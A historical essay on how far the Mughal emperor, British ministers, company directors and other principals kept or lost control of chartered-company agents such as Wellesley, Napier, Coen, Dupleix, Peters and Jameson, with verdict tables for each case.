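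Hastings argued that the emperor had forfeited the tribute by joining the Marathas. But the agreement of 1765 allowed the company to reduce the payment only after a foreign invasion of Bengal, and only in proportion to the damage. The company kept collecting the revenue under a grant whose main condition it no longer met. The emperor could neither make it pay nor take the office back, so he lost control of the company more completely than any of its other masters did.

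### Whether the emperor had any power to lose

Many historians would object that the emperor's loss of control was a legal fiction. A Persian army had sacked Delhi in 1739, and a year later a usurper seized the government of Bengal. When Shah Alam granted the diwani, he did not hold his own capital. *The Bengal Reversion, Another Exceptional Case* quotes the historian James Grant Duff, who wrote that the English then had "the Emperor's person in their power". It also points out that the English had installed a new nawab and signed a treaty with him six months before they asked the emperor to confirm their arrangements.

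This is right about who was stronger in 1765. In 1690 the emperor Aurangzeb made the company apologise and pay a fine for attacking him, but his successors had lost the power to do that long before Clive arrived. Most of the control that the emperors lost over Bengal therefore went to their own governors. The emperor's chief minister had also offered Clive the diwani in 1759, when the emperor was not in the company's hands, so the grant itself was not clearly against the emperor's wishes.

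But the bargain gave Shah Alam some control in the sense that Chin and colleagues use. Before 1765 he had no reliable way to obtain revenue from Bengal. The company paid him for the next six years, then stopped. He lost an income and two districts that he had actually held, which was a real loss, though smaller than losing an empire.

The Mughal emperor's authority was also valuable to the company because it made the company's rule look lawful. The company used his grant to resist Chatham's claim in 1767, and it kept striking coins in his name long after it stopped paying him. But he could not control how the company used his authority.

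### Disobeyed masters and conquered people

The emperor had appointed the company to an office, and it broke the terms. The people of Bengal lost far more than he did, but they did not lose control of the company, because they had never appointed it to anything and had no right to give it orders or remove it. The same is mostly true of the nawabs. The company made treaties with them and broke some of those treaties, but it did not act on their behalf.

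A company can conquer territory while fully obeying those who sent it, so these two losses are separate. Accounts of the company, including Miller's, often treat them as one.

After 1765, the population fared badly while the company's masters argued about money. The company at first left revenue collection to Indian deputies, and so avoided responsibility for the government it controlled. Keith says it took no effective steps to protect cultivators from excessive taxes. By his account, the famine of 1770 killed a third of the population, although later historians have questioned so high a figure. Even a governor who wanted to punish oppression found it difficult. Hastings told the directors in 1773 that legal proof was impossible to get in most cases, even when "the cries of the people" supported the charge.

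The British government restored its control over the company and by 1858 had complete authority over its administration, but the Indians who lived under that administration still had no vote. In 1833 a parliamentary committee had declared that the interests of Indians should come before those of Europeans wherever the two conflicted, but Indians had no power to make British officials follow this rule. Parliament did not let representative bodies in India choose candidates for the legislative councils until 1892, and even then the government had to nominate them.

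### Verdicts on the Crown, Parliament and the emperor

| Act | Principal | Where the principal stood | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| War against the Mughals, 1686-90 | Crown | James II gave the expedition his commission. | Kept control |
| Changes of nawab, 1757 and 1760, and war with Mir Qasim, 1763-64 | Crown and Parliament | They had left wars with Indian rulers to the company. | Kept control |
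| The diwani, 1765 | Crown and Parliament | Pitt had discouraged a similar plan, and the state then took a share of the revenue. | Bypassed |
| Salsette, 1774-82 | Parliament | Bombay made a treaty that broke the Act of 1773, and the company kept the island. | Bypassed |
| Changes of nawab, 1757 and 1760 | Emperor | The company did not yet hold an office from him, and his wishes are hard to establish. | Unclear |
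| Private use of the duty-free passes after 1757 | Emperor | The servants abused his grant, and he could not stop them. | Lost control |
| The diwani and its tribute, 1765-73 | Emperor | The company kept the revenue and stopped the tribute. | Lost control |

The second verdict depends on how broadly one reads the company's general permission to make war. Someone who thinks it did not include the right to replace a province's government would change the verdict to *bypassed*, because the Crown and Parliament left each new nawab in place. The verdict on the diwani would change to *lost control* only if ministers had wanted the company to give the revenue back and had not dared to insist, but in 1767 they were asking for the revenue themselves.

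## Cases after 1784 in which ministers and directors wanted different things

Under the Act of 1784, the governor-general answered to both the directors and the Board of Control in London, and he could not obey both when they disagreed. The directors paid him and could recall him, while the ministers on the Board made the final decisions on policy.

Richard Wellesley, governor-general from 1798 to 1805, was in this position within months of reaching India. In May 1798 the directors allowed him to hire ships built in India and re-let them to merchants there at the company's normal freight rate. That October he hired the ships but let their owners set their own rates. This threatened the London shipowners, who had allies among the directors. Philips found that Henry Dundas, the minister who ran the Board, secretly approved. The directors saw the change as disobedience and ordered Wellesley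 to keep to their terms, but in 1800 they heard that he had hired Indian-built ships again.

### How secret orders reached India

Most directors did not know what orders the governor-general received on war and diplomacy. The Secret Committee passed on the Board's secret orders and brought back the replies, according to The National Archives' *Political and Secret Department*, a catalogue of the company's records. The committee's three members were normally the chairman, the deputy chairman and a senior director. The Board wrote a draft, a company official turned it into a despatch, and the three men signed it. The despatch could order a war without the other twenty-one directors seeing it. The committee and its staff swore an oath of secrecy, which they mostly kept.

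Philips shows that for decades the committee drafted some secret despatches itself and argued with the Board about others, although the usual account was that it could neither discuss nor disclose what it signed. If the Board insisted, members could sign "acting ministerially only", which meant that they were doing a legal duty and did not endorse the contents, and could record their reasons in a minute. In the autumn of 1802 Lord Castlereagh, the Board's new president, twice asked the committee to forward sealed orders about French and Dutch settlements in India, and both times it made him reveal the contents. George Tierney, a later president, let the chairmen draft all the secret despatches. The committee's influence lasted until 1829, when Lord Ellenborough, then president of the Board and from 1842 governor-general, held it to the letter of the law.

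### The conquests that ministers encouraged

Dundas wanted to expand British India. By June 1798 a report had reached London that Tipu Sultan, the ruler of Mysore in southern India, had invited the French to help him against the British. Dundas told Wellesley to attack first if the report was true or if Tipu was preparing for war. The Secret Committee's members disagreed. Jacob Bosanquet, the company's chairman, suspected a French trick to draw the company into a war and wondered whether it would be wiser to delay. British troops invaded Mysore early in 1799, and Tipu died when they stormed his capital that May.

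Dundas then urged Wellesley to annex the whole of Mysore, which was more than Wellesley thought safe. Wellesley gave part of it to an ally and put a dependent ruler over much of the rest. Dundas had also advised him to take over the government of the Carnatic (the country around Madras) and to replace the army of Oudh, a large state in the north, with the company's troops. In January 1800 Wellesley teased Dundas about his "voracious appetite for lands" and offered him Oudh and the Carnatic for supper.

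Dundas's support weakened when he saw the cost. Wellesley wanted to increase the army from 80,000 men to 150,000, and at the end of 1800 Dundas told him that 95,000 was enough. Dundas left the Board a few months later. In 1801 Wellesley took over the Carnatic, as Dundas had advised. In Oudh, Wellesley went well beyond a change of troops and forced the ruler to give up territory and let the governor-general control the government of the rest.

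Castlereagh, who took charge of the Board in 1802, confirmed both acquisitions but hinted that Wellesley now had enough land. That September he complained privately to Dundas about a smaller gain near Surat, on the west coast. Coming after Oudh and the Carnatic, it looked to him like a systematic plan to expand "in defiance of the recorded sense of Parliament". In April 1803 he drafted an order to give the district back. When he learned that the Peshwa, the nominal head of the Marathas, had approved the transfer, he cancelled the order and congratulated Wellesley.

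His treatment of the Maratha war was even less steady. A rival chief had driven the Peshwa out of his capital, Poona, and on 31 December 1802 the Peshwa signed the Treaty of Bassein in return for British help. He agreed to keep company troops at Poona and to let the British mediate his disputes with other Indian princes. Dundas had asked Wellesley for such a treaty years earlier. When the news reached London in May 1803, Wellesley's brother Henry called on Castlereagh, who promptly wrote to approve the treaty. Castlereagh later admitted that he had not read the papers. Bosanquet warned him that the treaty would lead to war with the other Maratha chiefs. On 20 June Wellesley was still assuring London that there would be no war, but a week later he told his commander-in-chief to prepare for one, and fighting began in August.

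In December Castlereagh finally studied the correspondence. On 6 March 1804 he sent a despatch that criticised the treaty and proposed moving the troops out of Poona. By the time it arrived, Wellesley had beaten two of the chiefs. In May the younger Pitt returned to power with several of Wellesley's friends, and Castlereagh came to favour the policy again. Then another chief, Holkar, inflicted defeats on the British, and Pitt decided to remove Wellesley. Lord Cornwallis, an elderly former governor-general, replaced him in 1805. That October Castlereagh and the Secret Committee forbade the government in India to take any territory west of the river Jumna.

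### What the directors objected to

The directors' main grievance directly related to the wars was about money. The company sent silver to India to buy the goods it sold in London. Between March 1798 and March 1800 it borrowed and sent more than £2.5 million. Wellesley spent it on his wars, although Dundas had warned him that money sent for trade must not go to anything else. The directors could not easily stop him from London, because if they stopped sending silver, they would have less to sell.

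In 1802 the chairmen agreed to keep Wellesley in office only if he received orders to cut his spending. Castlereagh's plan, sent to India that November, was for the company to borrow in London at 5 per cent and pay off Indian debt at 8 per cent. The company went into debt at home, and over the next three years the directors sent out £4.2 million in silver. Wellesley had promised to carry out the plan, but he spent the silver on the Maratha war. The company's Indian debt rose from about £10 million in 1799 to more than £26 million in 1807.

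Appointments caused more quarrels. Wellesley put his brother Henry in charge of the territory Oudh had given up, but the directors thought the post should have gone to one of the company's servants. They cancelled Wellesley's choice of advocate-general for Bengal and sent out their own man. Wellesley had also opened, without waiting for London's approval, a college in Calcutta to train the company's civil servants.

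In 1804 the directors accused Wellesley of acting without consulting his council and of failing to keep London informed. The second charge was plainly true. Many of his letters to the Secret Committee consisted of printed extracts from a newspaper, the *Calcutta Gazette*. War with Holkar broke out in April 1804, and in late March 1805 London had still received no report of it from him.

The directors also had a commercial reason to dislike Wellesley, which makes their objections to conquest harder to judge. Philips reports that Wellesley, Bosanquet and several others on both sides of the dispute traced the hostility to Wellesley's policy on private trade and shipping. Bosanquet did object to the conquests on principle, though other directors may have cared more about the shipping. In December 1803 Bosanquet signed the despatch confirming the Oudh treaty only because the law required it, and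 recorded that the measures seemed to him "fundamentally unjust". He had also predicted the Maratha war before anyone in London knew how it would turn out.

### The censure of 1805

Early in 1805 the directors tried to put their judgement of Wellesley on record. Charles Grant, the deputy chairman, wrote a very long despatch that condemned his wars, his treaties and his way of governing. The company's clerks had spent more than nine months collecting the material, and all but one of the directors supported the despatch.

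The despatch needed the Board's approval. Castlereagh said he agreed with much of it, but he divided it in two. He rejected the part about Wellesley's policy towards Indian states since 1798, because he wanted to avoid "the appearance of a general censure". He approved a softened version of the complaints about Wellesley's conduct towards his superiors. Wellesley had left India by the time it arrived.

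The directors had condemned Wellesley's conquests at length, but a minister removed the passage from the official letter. The edit spared Wellesley and also distorted the record, because someone who read only that letter would conclude that the directors objected to his disobedience and had nothing to say about his conquests.

In May 1806 the proprietors voted by 928 to 195 to approve the directors' efforts to prevent conquest. The vote had no effect on policy, because the proprietors could no longer reverse decisions that the Board approved. The directors could not make the government give up territory in India, but they had more success with an appointment. Cornwallis had died soon after arriving in India, and ministers wanted Lord Lauderdale to replace his temporary successor, Sir George Barlow. The directors voted 18 to 4 against removing Barlow. Ministers then cancelled Barlow's appointment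 themselves, but they still could not get Lauderdale accepted, and both sides settled on Lord Minto.

| Act | Principal | Where the principal stood | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| War with Mysore, 1799 | Ministers | Dundas told Wellesley to attack. | Kept control |
| War with Mysore, 1799 | Directors | The three who saw the order had doubts, and the others' wishes are hard to establish. | Unclear |
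| The Carnatic, 1801 | Ministers | Dundas had advised it. | Kept control |
| Oudh, 1801 | Ministers | Wellesley went further than Dundas had advised, and Castlereagh confirmed the treaty. | Bypassed |
| The Carnatic and Oudh, 1801 | Directors | They objected afterwards, and could not overrule the Board. | Unclear |
| Maratha war, 1803-05 | Ministers | They had wanted a treaty, did not order a war, and kept the gains. | Bypassed |
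| Maratha war, 1803-05 | Directors | They had told Wellesley to cut spending, and the Board blocked their protest. | Lost control |
| Maratha war, 1803-05 | Parliament | It had declared against conquest, and the Commons thanked Wellesley for his victories. | Bypassed |

Castlereagh's letter approving the treaty left London in mid-May 1803, too late to influence the Maratha war, which began in August. The letter therefore does not show that ministers had authorised the fighting. The directors had sent their demand for economy nine months before the war, early enough for it to arrive.

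Wellesley got as far as he did partly because he answered to both ministers and directors and could appeal to one against the other. While Dundas ran the Board, Wellesley could ignore the directors on shipping. Later, his brother in London could put his case to Castlereagh before the directors put theirs. Henry Addington, the prime minister from 1801 to 1804, advised him to ignore the directors' hostility but would not confront them on his behalf because he needed the votes of their friends in the Commons. Ministers and directors restrained each other more than they restrained Wellesley until he began to lose battles.

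### Sind, 1843

Sind, the lower valley of the Indus in what is now Pakistan, belonged to several related rulers known as amirs. In the late 1830s the British forced treaties on them and marched troops through their land to invade Afghanistan. The invasion ended in disaster, and according to Huttenback's *British Relations with Sind 1799-1843* (1962), only one of the 16,000 people who tried to leave Kabul survived.

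Ellenborough became governor-general in February 1842. He announced that British India was content with its existing borders, and wrote a memorandum arguing that further expansion would endanger its stability and strain its finances. The Secret Committee sent its "entire and most cordial approbation". Both he and his superiors were therefore on record against further expansion a year before the conquest.

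#### What Ellenborough left to Napier

British officials suspected some of the amirs of having plotted against them during the Afghan war. In September 1842 Ellenborough decided to punish the guilty ones with a new treaty that would take some of their land. The case against them rested largely on letters that they denied writing. James Outram, the chief British political officer in Sind, had doubts about one of the letters. Ellenborough left the question to Sir Charles Napier, the general commanding in Sind, and promised to support whatever he decided. Napier had just arrived and knew little about the country.

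Ellenborough took one day to deal with Napier's case against the amirs, which came with fifty-seven enclosures. He confused two amirs named Nasir Khan, so the new treaty took land from the wrong one. He also closed the political department in Sind, his only source of information there apart from Napier. The Duke of Wellington told him that other members of the cabinet were unhappy about how much he had left to Napier.

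Napier, who was sixty, wanted glory and had written that he hoped to enrich his daughters. He wrote in his diary, "We have no right to seize Scinde, yet we shall do so." He also hoped to act on his own responsibility, "going right before there is time to set me wrong". In January 1843, although neither side had declared war, he marched into the desert and blew up an undefended fort.

All but one of the amirs signed the new treaty on 12 February. Outram, who was negotiating with them at Hyderabad, begged Napier to halt because the advance was frightening the amirs and enraging their followers. Napier refused on the 13th and marched on. The followers attacked the British residency, and on 17 February Napier defeated the amirs' army at Miani. Estimates of the army's dead run from two to six thousand, and the British lost sixty-three. Napier's share of the captured treasure was £70,000. He never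 sent Ellenborough the notes of Outram's meetings, in which the amirs denied the charges. In his report of the battle, he wrongly dated the amirs' signatures to 14 February, which made his refusal to halt the day before look more reasonable.

Gilbert writes in the encyclopedia entry *Ellenborough, Earl of* that, to annex Sind, Ellenborough deliberately gave Napier the freedom to provoke the amirs. As motives, Gilbert cites the value of the Indus for trade, Sind's position near a pass into India, and the profits from controlling the opium trade. Huttenback thinks Ellenborough was sincere when he renounced expansion, and blames the combination of two ambitious men and slow letters. Ellenborough is responsible on either account, because he gave Napier permission to use force, let him judge the evidence, and annexed the country after the victory. Napier misled him about important facts, but Ellenborough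 had chosen to depend on Napier's word.

#### Why the cabinet kept Sind

The cabinet had not ordered the conquest of Sind and did not want it. W. E. Gladstone, who joined the cabinet in 1843, later recalled that all its members had been against annexation. Lord Fitzgerald, the president of the Board, had advised Ellenborough to avoid hostilities in Sind. On 3 June 1843, more than three months after the battle of Miani, Fitzgerald's successor, Lord Ripon, wrote to press Ellenborough not to extend British territory. In the 1840s a letter to India and its reply rarely took less than three months and could take a year. Ellenborough complained that London had sent him too few instructions. Sir Robert Peel, the prime minister, replied that the government at home did not exist merely to approve what governors-general had done.

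Peel then approved the annexation of Sind anyway. He thought the treatment of the amirs disgraceful, but he wrote that time, distance and events might have left ministers with no alternative to keeping the territory. Napier had destroyed its government, and the amirs were in exile. Ellenborough warned that letting them return would lead to another war. Early in 1844 Lord Ashley, a reformer from Peel's own party, asked the Commons to support restoring them. Peel argued that restoring or compensating them would cost more than Sind's revenue could bear, and Ashley lost by 164 votes to 9, with many abstentions.

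Peel may not have been as helpless as he said. British troops had left Afghanistan in 1842, and Gilbert notes that the ruler whom the war was meant to remove had then returned to power. Keeping Sind was also expensive, at nearly £1 million a year according to Joseph Hume, a member of Parliament. But Afghanistan had a ruler ready to take over, while in Sind the British would have had to rebuild the government they had just overthrown and might have had to defend it. Giving up Sind might also have meant disowning a governor-general and a victorious general when Peel's party was in difficulty. On balance, he seems to have kept Sind because he thought giving it up would be worse, so the cabinet had lost control. Someone who finds the Afghan comparison more persuasive would say that the cabinet had only been bypassed.

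*Inadvertent Expansion* opens with Sind, which Anderson counts as a conquest that the capital had not authorised. This is true of London, but the governor-general in Calcutta, Lord Ellenborough, had let his general decide. Anderson quotes an October 1843 letter in which Ellenborough defended the conquest to Queen Victoria, telling her that in India "to exist we must continue to be supreme." Eighteen months before writing it, Ellenborough had called the existing borders sufficient.

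#### The recall of Ellenborough

The directors and some of the proprietors were angrier than the cabinet. In November 1843 eight proprietors proposed a resolution that called the overthrow of the amirs unjust and asked the directors to seek redress. Others introduced a similar one in January 1844. Both groups withdrew their resolutions in February under pressure from the government.

In April the directors recalled Ellenborough against the wishes of the cabinet, citing insubordination and his long absences from Bengal. Huttenback thinks the real reasons were that he had annexed Sind against the company's will and that the annexation was costly. Gilbert also mentions Ellenborough's war in the Maratha state of Gwalior and his thoughts of attacking the Sikhs in the Punjab. The directors were therefore judging his whole policy rather than only the annexation of Sind.

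Ellenborough's recall did not reverse the conquest of Sind, because the directors could not give the country back without the Board's consent. Napier, who had fought the war, stayed on as governor until 1847. Ministers made Ellenborough an earl, and he later returned to the Board of Control as its president. An ambitious successor could see that the directors might recall him for seizing territory, but that the government might reward him and would probably keep the territory.

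| Principal | Where the principal stood | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Ellenborough | He let Napier judge the evidence and use force. | Kept control |
| Cabinet | It opposed annexation, but thought reversing it would be worse. | Lost control |
| Directors | They opposed it, and could dismiss Ellenborough but not return Sind. | Lost control |
| Proprietors | Critics withdrew their resolutions, so the majority's view is unknown. | Unclear |
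| Parliament | The Commons refused to restore the amirs. | Bypassed |

The company's directors in London opposed the conquest of Sind and dismissed the governor-general who had allowed it, but they still had to pay for it from the revenues they managed.

### Whether the company was still a company

By 1843 the company had not traded for ten years. Ministers in effect chose the governor-general, and the Board could rewrite the directors' letters. Napier was a royal army officer who owed his Indian post to his brother's political influence. One could therefore reasonably object that the company was a department of state after 1784, and that these cases involve a government and its own officials.

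This objection does not change the verdicts on ministers and Parliament. Dundas wanted the war with Mysore and Peel's cabinet did not want Sind, whatever one calls the organisation in between. But if the objection is right, the cabinet's loss of control over Sind is evidence of how hard it was to govern distant officials, and we can learn little from it about chartered companies.

The objection is weaker for the directors under Wellesley. The company was still trading, and it had borrowed the silver that he diverted to the Maratha war. Unlike a government department, the directors had to answer to shareholders and lenders for the money, so they can still be said to have lost control over that war.

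The case that the directors lost control is weaker for Sind. They had little say in frontier policy by then, and a party with no right to decide on a war does not lose control when someone else starts one. Yet the directors could dismiss a governor-general whom the cabinet wanted to keep, which no ordinary department could have done. They also still had a right to his obedience, at least on spending, and he had ignored their wishes. That is enough to keep the verdict that they lost control, but anyone who thinks the Board's power left them no real authority would have reason to remove them from the table for Sind.

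## Who lost control in the Dutch, French, German and later British companies

In Sind, a general on the frontier took territory even though the cabinet and the directors had both opposed doing so. Other chartered companies had similar men: Jan Pieterszoon Coen in Java, Joseph-François Dupleix in southern India, Carl Peters in East Africa and Leander Starr Jameson in southern Africa. Each answered to different superiors, only some of whom lost control of him.

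### Coen's seizure of Jakarta, 1619

The Dutch directors had wanted a base in Asia for ten years before they got one. In 1609 they told their first governor-general, Pieter Both, to find a "rendezvous", a harbour for refitting ships and storing goods until the fleet sailed home. According to Day (1904), in *The Policy and Administration of the Dutch in Java*, they suggested Bantam in western Java or Johor near Singapore, and told Both to ask the ruler of Jakarta for a site. They instructed successive governors-general never to make war unless forced, and to take special care to stay at peace with Bantam and with Mataram, which ruled most of central and eastern Java.

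Coen had told the directors that he disagreed. In January 1614 he sent them a long treatise in which he asked for a great fleet and enough settlers to plant a colony, and warned them not to expect steady profits until they had founded a state. Van Goor, in *Empires*, reads it as an application for the post of governor-general. Later that year, as the company's second-in-command in Asia, Coen wrote to the directors that trade could not survive without war, or war without trade. They knew his views when they appointed him governor-general in October 1617.

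Under a contract of 1610, the ruler of Jakarta, a vassal of Bantam, let the Dutch put up trading buildings in return for payment. Kielstra's *De stichting van Batavia* ("The founding of Batavia") describes how Coen first tried to buy a provisional base as well. He offered the ruler a large sum for it late in 1617, on the orders of the governor-general he was about to replace. Bantam worked against the offer, and the ruler became less willing to accept it. Meanwhile, Coen was building a warehouse with walls three feet thick, although the contract banned fortifications. In October 1618 he and his council resolved to finish a complete fort without consulting the ruler again.

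That December an English fleet seized a Dutch ship off Bantam and joined the ruler of Jakarta against the Dutch. Coen destroyed the English post in the town and fought the fleet without a clear result. He was short of gunpowder, so he sailed to the Moluccas for reinforcements. The garrison he left behind agreed to surrender, but Bantam stopped the handover because it did not want the English or its vassal, the ruler of Jakarta, to profit. Bantam then deposed the ruler. When Coen returned on 28 May 1619, the English had withdrawn and only Bantam's troops opposed him. He took the town two days later with about a thousand men and burned it.

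Coen could argue that his enemies had forced the war on him. Kielstra sees little reason to doubt that Bantam had planned a surprise attack on the Dutch in August 1618. Romein and Romein-Verschoor (1977), in *Erflaters van onze beschaving*, a collection of Dutch biographical portraits, treat the supposed attack as a pretext. They point out that the men Coen drove out of Jakarta had been restraining his other enemies, and that he lost only one soldier in the assault. In their view, he did not intend to wait for more warnings from home against violence. The fighting of December 1618 was arguably defensive, but by May the fort was no longer in serious danger, so the conquest of the town went beyond the directors' instructions.

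The directors' response was about details. Coen wanted to call the place New Hoorn, after his birthplace, but they insisted on Batavia. They also sent a design for the fort by the engineer Simon Stevin, after consulting Prince Maurice, the commander of the republic's forces. Much like Lord Hastings over Singapore, they had been *bypassed*, because they had asked for a base and their agent ignored the conditions. Someone who gives more weight to Coen's appointment would say they had *kept control*, since they chose a man who had told them he believed in war.

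The directors could have refused the town, as their next major decision shows. In 1619 they made peace with the English company and agreed to share the spice trade. Coen was furious and wrote that the English had no claim to a grain of sand in the Moluccas. He rushed out an order to buy up spices before the official news arrived, but he followed the directors' policy far enough to let the English build a new trading house at Batavia.

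In 1621 Coen conquered the main island of Banda, the source of the world's nutmeg. The instructions to Both had called for a monopoly in the region by every available means. In 1612 a retired official, Jacques l'Hermite, had written a report that proposed conquering Banda and expelling its people, and van Goor says the directors adopted its recommendations. Romein and Romein-Verschoor put the island's population at 15,000, of whom about 800 were left to deport. Soldiers had killed hundreds, and thousands had starved in the mountains. The directors may not have wanted so many deaths, but the conquest followed from what they had asked for.

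### Whether Dutch control decayed

Later governors-general did much as Coen had. Ernst van Veen, in an essay printed just before van Goor's, names two empire builders besides Coen: Antonio van Diemen, who organised the conquest of Malacca, and Rijckloff van Goens, who drove the Portuguese from the Malabar coast. He thinks they expanded "more by connivance than full agreement" of the directors. Knaap and den Heijer (2025), in *The Founding of an Asian Empire (1602–1635)*, also stress how much the commanders in Asia improvised.

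In *Principals and Agents, Colonialists and Company Men* (1996), the sociologist Julia Adams argues that the Dutch directors' hold on their servants weakened over time because the servants gained alternatives to the company. In the seventeenth century, a Dutchman who wanted to get rich in Asia needed the company for his post, his cargo space and a way to send his money home. In the eighteenth, English traders would buy his goods and send his money to Europe. Her evidence includes the servants' illicit dealings with the English and their use of English channels for their savings. In Hejeebu's terms, English partners increased what a servant could gain by disobeying and reduced what he would lose if dismissed.

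Adams also warns that a principal who gives an agent military or political power risks creating a second principal who competes with the first, as Fassotte (2022) summarises the argument in *Information Management Across a Dispersed Geography*. The government at Batavia had the ships and soldiers, and it gave orders to the other Dutch posts in Asia.

Fassotte's own findings cast doubt on the word "decay". He studied letters between Surat, Batavia and Amsterdam from 1647 to 1650, when the company was near the height of its success. Its agents shaped what they told their superiors to suit themselves, and Fassotte found no clear sign that the correspondence restrained them. If control was already that weak in the 1640s, there was less of it to lose later. Agents at Surat may have been unusually hard to control, though, because the Mughals governed the port and the Dutch could not shut out their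 competitors there.

Control also varied with the governor. According to *Communication, administration and secrecy*, part of a study of the company's wars, Governor-General Joan Maatsuiker left a striking number of decisions to the directors in the mid-seventeenth century. *Calling the shots*, from the same study, describes how he refused to use force against English ships off Sumatra because he knew what was at stake for the directors. In July 1660 Van Goens, who served under him, moved against the English on Ceylon on his own initiative.

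In the eighteenth century some Dutch officials blamed the wars on private greed. Day cites a governor named Hartingh, who wrote in 1761 that peace was bad for a governor's finances and wished that the company had remained a merchant. But four years later the company's government in Asia refused to help a fugitive prince who offered it privileges in return, saying that it had enough territory. Officials could therefore still decline a war late in the company's life.

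Wezel and Ruef (2017), in *Agents with Principles*, look much further down the hierarchy. They use the records of more than half a million seafarers who served the company between 1700 and 1796 to study what kept them from deserting. Monitoring worked while the company treated private trade as subordinate to its chain of command. When the company put private trade above that chain, ties among the men worked better. This qualifies Adams's argument without refuting it. Supervision could still work in the century when she thinks control was failing, and its success depended partly on the company's own rules. But Adams is mainly concerned with men who could start a war or divert the trade of a province, which a deserting sailor could not do.

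| Act | Principal | Where the principal stood | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jakarta, 1619 | Directors | They wanted a base without a war, and kept the town. | Bypassed |
| Jakarta, 1619 | States-General | Its charter let the company build forts and make war in its name. | Kept control |
| Banda, 1621 | Directors | They had demanded a monopoly and adopted a report that proposed conquest. | Kept control |
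| Illicit private trade, eighteenth century | Directors | They banned most of it and could not stop it. | Lost control |

As in Bengal, the directors' clearest failure was over their servants' private business.

### Dupleix and his recall, 1749 to 1754

The French company was closer to its government than the English and Dutch companies were to theirs. Royal commissioners supervised its directors, and its shareholders had little say in policy. Dupleix, its governor-general at Pondicherry, therefore answered to the king's ministers almost as directly as to the company.

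The peace of 1748 left Dupleix with troops and no European enemy. The next year he lent them to Chanda Sahib, who wanted to be nawab of the Carnatic, and Muzaffar Jang, who wanted to rule Hyderabad, the large state to its north. In August 1749 they defeated and killed the reigning nawab at Ambur. Muzaffar Jang became ruler of Hyderabad at the end of 1750, and he rewarded the French company with land and Dupleix with titles and an income. The English company backed a rival nawab, Muhammad Ali, so the two companies were soon fighting each other while their governments were at peace.

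No one in Paris had ordered this. Dupleix told his superiors that his allies' revenues would pay for the war, which sounded plausible while he was winning. In 1752 a French force surrendered near Trichinopoly, and Chanda Sahib's enemies killed him. Dupleix played down his defeats. The directors wanted cargoes and dividends, and as the war dragged on they urged him to end it.

In 1753 the ministers decided to replace Dupleix and sent Charles Godeheu, one of the company's directors, with authority to arrest him if he resisted. Godeheu landed at Pondicherry in August 1754, and Dupleix left for France that October. In December Godeheu signed a provisional treaty with the governor of Madras. Both companies were to give up their Indian offices, keep out of the quarrels of Indian princes, and hold roughly equal territory on the coast. The treaty required the French to surrender most of what Dupleix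 had gained.

The surrender never fully happened, because the Seven Years' War began before the two sides had ratified the treaty in Europe. Godeheu also left French troops in Hyderabad under Charles de Bussy, who in 1753 had obtained the revenues of four coastal districts, the Northern Circars, to pay them. France kept the districts until British forces conquered them in 1758-59.

Admirers of Dupleix later accused the ministers of throwing away an empire, which they could have done only if they controlled it. Recalling him was an easier decision than Peel's over Sind, because Dupleix was losing and the British government was pressing for a settlement. The ministers could therefore give up his policy without disowning a victorious general. Dupleix had bypassed them, and they had raised little objection to his early gains. Their approval depended on the results, and they were able to stop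 him when those turned bad, although it took them five years from his first intervention.

| Principal | Where the principal stood | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Ministers | They accepted the early gains, then removed Dupleix and kept Bussy's districts. | Bypassed |
| Directors | They gave no order for the war, and one of them carried out the recall. | Bypassed |
| Shareholders | They had little say, and their wishes are hard to establish. | Unclear |

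### Peters and Bismarck, 1884 to 1885

Peters answered to no government when he went to Africa. In March 1884, at twenty-seven, he helped found the Society for German Colonization in Berlin. The society raised money from private subscribers and sent him to East Africa to acquire land. When he reached Zanzibar that November, the German consul gave him a message from the Foreign Office that he could not expect the empire to protect him or anything he acquired.

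He crossed to the mainland with three companions. In about six weeks he collected a dozen treaties in which local leaders supposedly gave their land and all rights of government to the society. The treaties were in German, which the leaders who put their marks on them could not read. Some of them probably thought they were making a pact of friendship. The sultan of Zanzibar also claimed much of the same land.

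Peters was back in Berlin in February 1885, while the European powers were finishing a conference there on the future of Africa. The day after it closed, the emperor signed a charter placing the territory under German protection and leaving the society to govern it. Otto von Bismarck, the chancellor, had until recently shown little interest in colonies. Historians disagree about why he changed his mind. Their explanations include the elections of 1884, pressure from merchants, his relations with Britain and the fear that other powers would shut Germany out. When the sultan protested, Bismarck sent warships, and the sultan gave way that August.

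*Inadvertent Expansion* classes the German case as an "inadvertent annexation", which fits the order of events, since the treaties came before the decision in Berlin. But Peters was a private subject whom the state had expressly declined to support, so he was not its agent and Bismarck could not have lost control of him. In February 1885 Bismarck could have ignored the treaties without consequence, because Germany had no troops in the country and no public promise to keep. The society did not lose control of Peters either, because he got what it had sent him to get.

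Peters tried again in 1889. Without official approval, he led an expedition inland and made a treaty with the ruler of Buganda, in what is now Uganda. But the German government did not have to accept his gains, and in July 1890 Bismarck's successor gave up Germany's claims there in an agreement with Britain that gave Germany the North Sea island of Heligoland.

In the terms used here, Bismarck chose a bad agent but did not lose control of it, because the company was incompetent rather than disobedient. A better argument that he did lose control is that his plan for a cheap colony failed. He had hoped that merchants would govern the colonies at their own expense. In 1888 the company took over the coastal towns, and a revolt drove its officials out of most of them. The German parliament paid for an army to put down the revolt, and in 1891 the state took over the administration.

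| Act | Principal | Where the principal stood | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaties of 1884 | Society for German Colonization | It sent Peters to acquire land. | Kept control |
| Treaties of 1884 | German government | It had refused to support him, and he was not its agent. | None |
| Charter of 1885 | German government | Bismarck chose to grant it. | Kept control |

### The Jameson Raid, 1895 to 1896

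The British South Africa Company received its charter in 1889 and governed what became Rhodesia. Cecil Rhodes, its founder and managing director, was also prime minister of the Cape Colony. Jameson, a doctor and close friend of Rhodes, administered the company's territory.

On 29 December 1895 Jameson invaded the Transvaal with about 500 men, most of them company police. The Transvaal was an independent Boer republic with the richest goldfields in the world. Jameson was supposed to support a rising by British and other foreign residents of Johannesburg, who paid most of the taxes and had almost no vote, but the rising had not begun. The Boers surrounded him, and he surrendered on 2 January. The company gained nothing, so there is no acquisition to judge, but the raid is a good test of who controlled the company's armed men.

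#### Rhodes and the company

Rhodes had planned the invasion. He helped to pay for the conspiracy, had arms smuggled into Johannesburg, and put Jameson's force on the border. Jameson carried an undated letter from the conspirators in the city, asking him to rescue them. When they lost their nerve at the end of December, telegrams from Rhodes's circle and messengers from Johannesburg told Jameson to wait, but he went anyway. Rhodes wrote a last telegram to stop him, but it did not get through.

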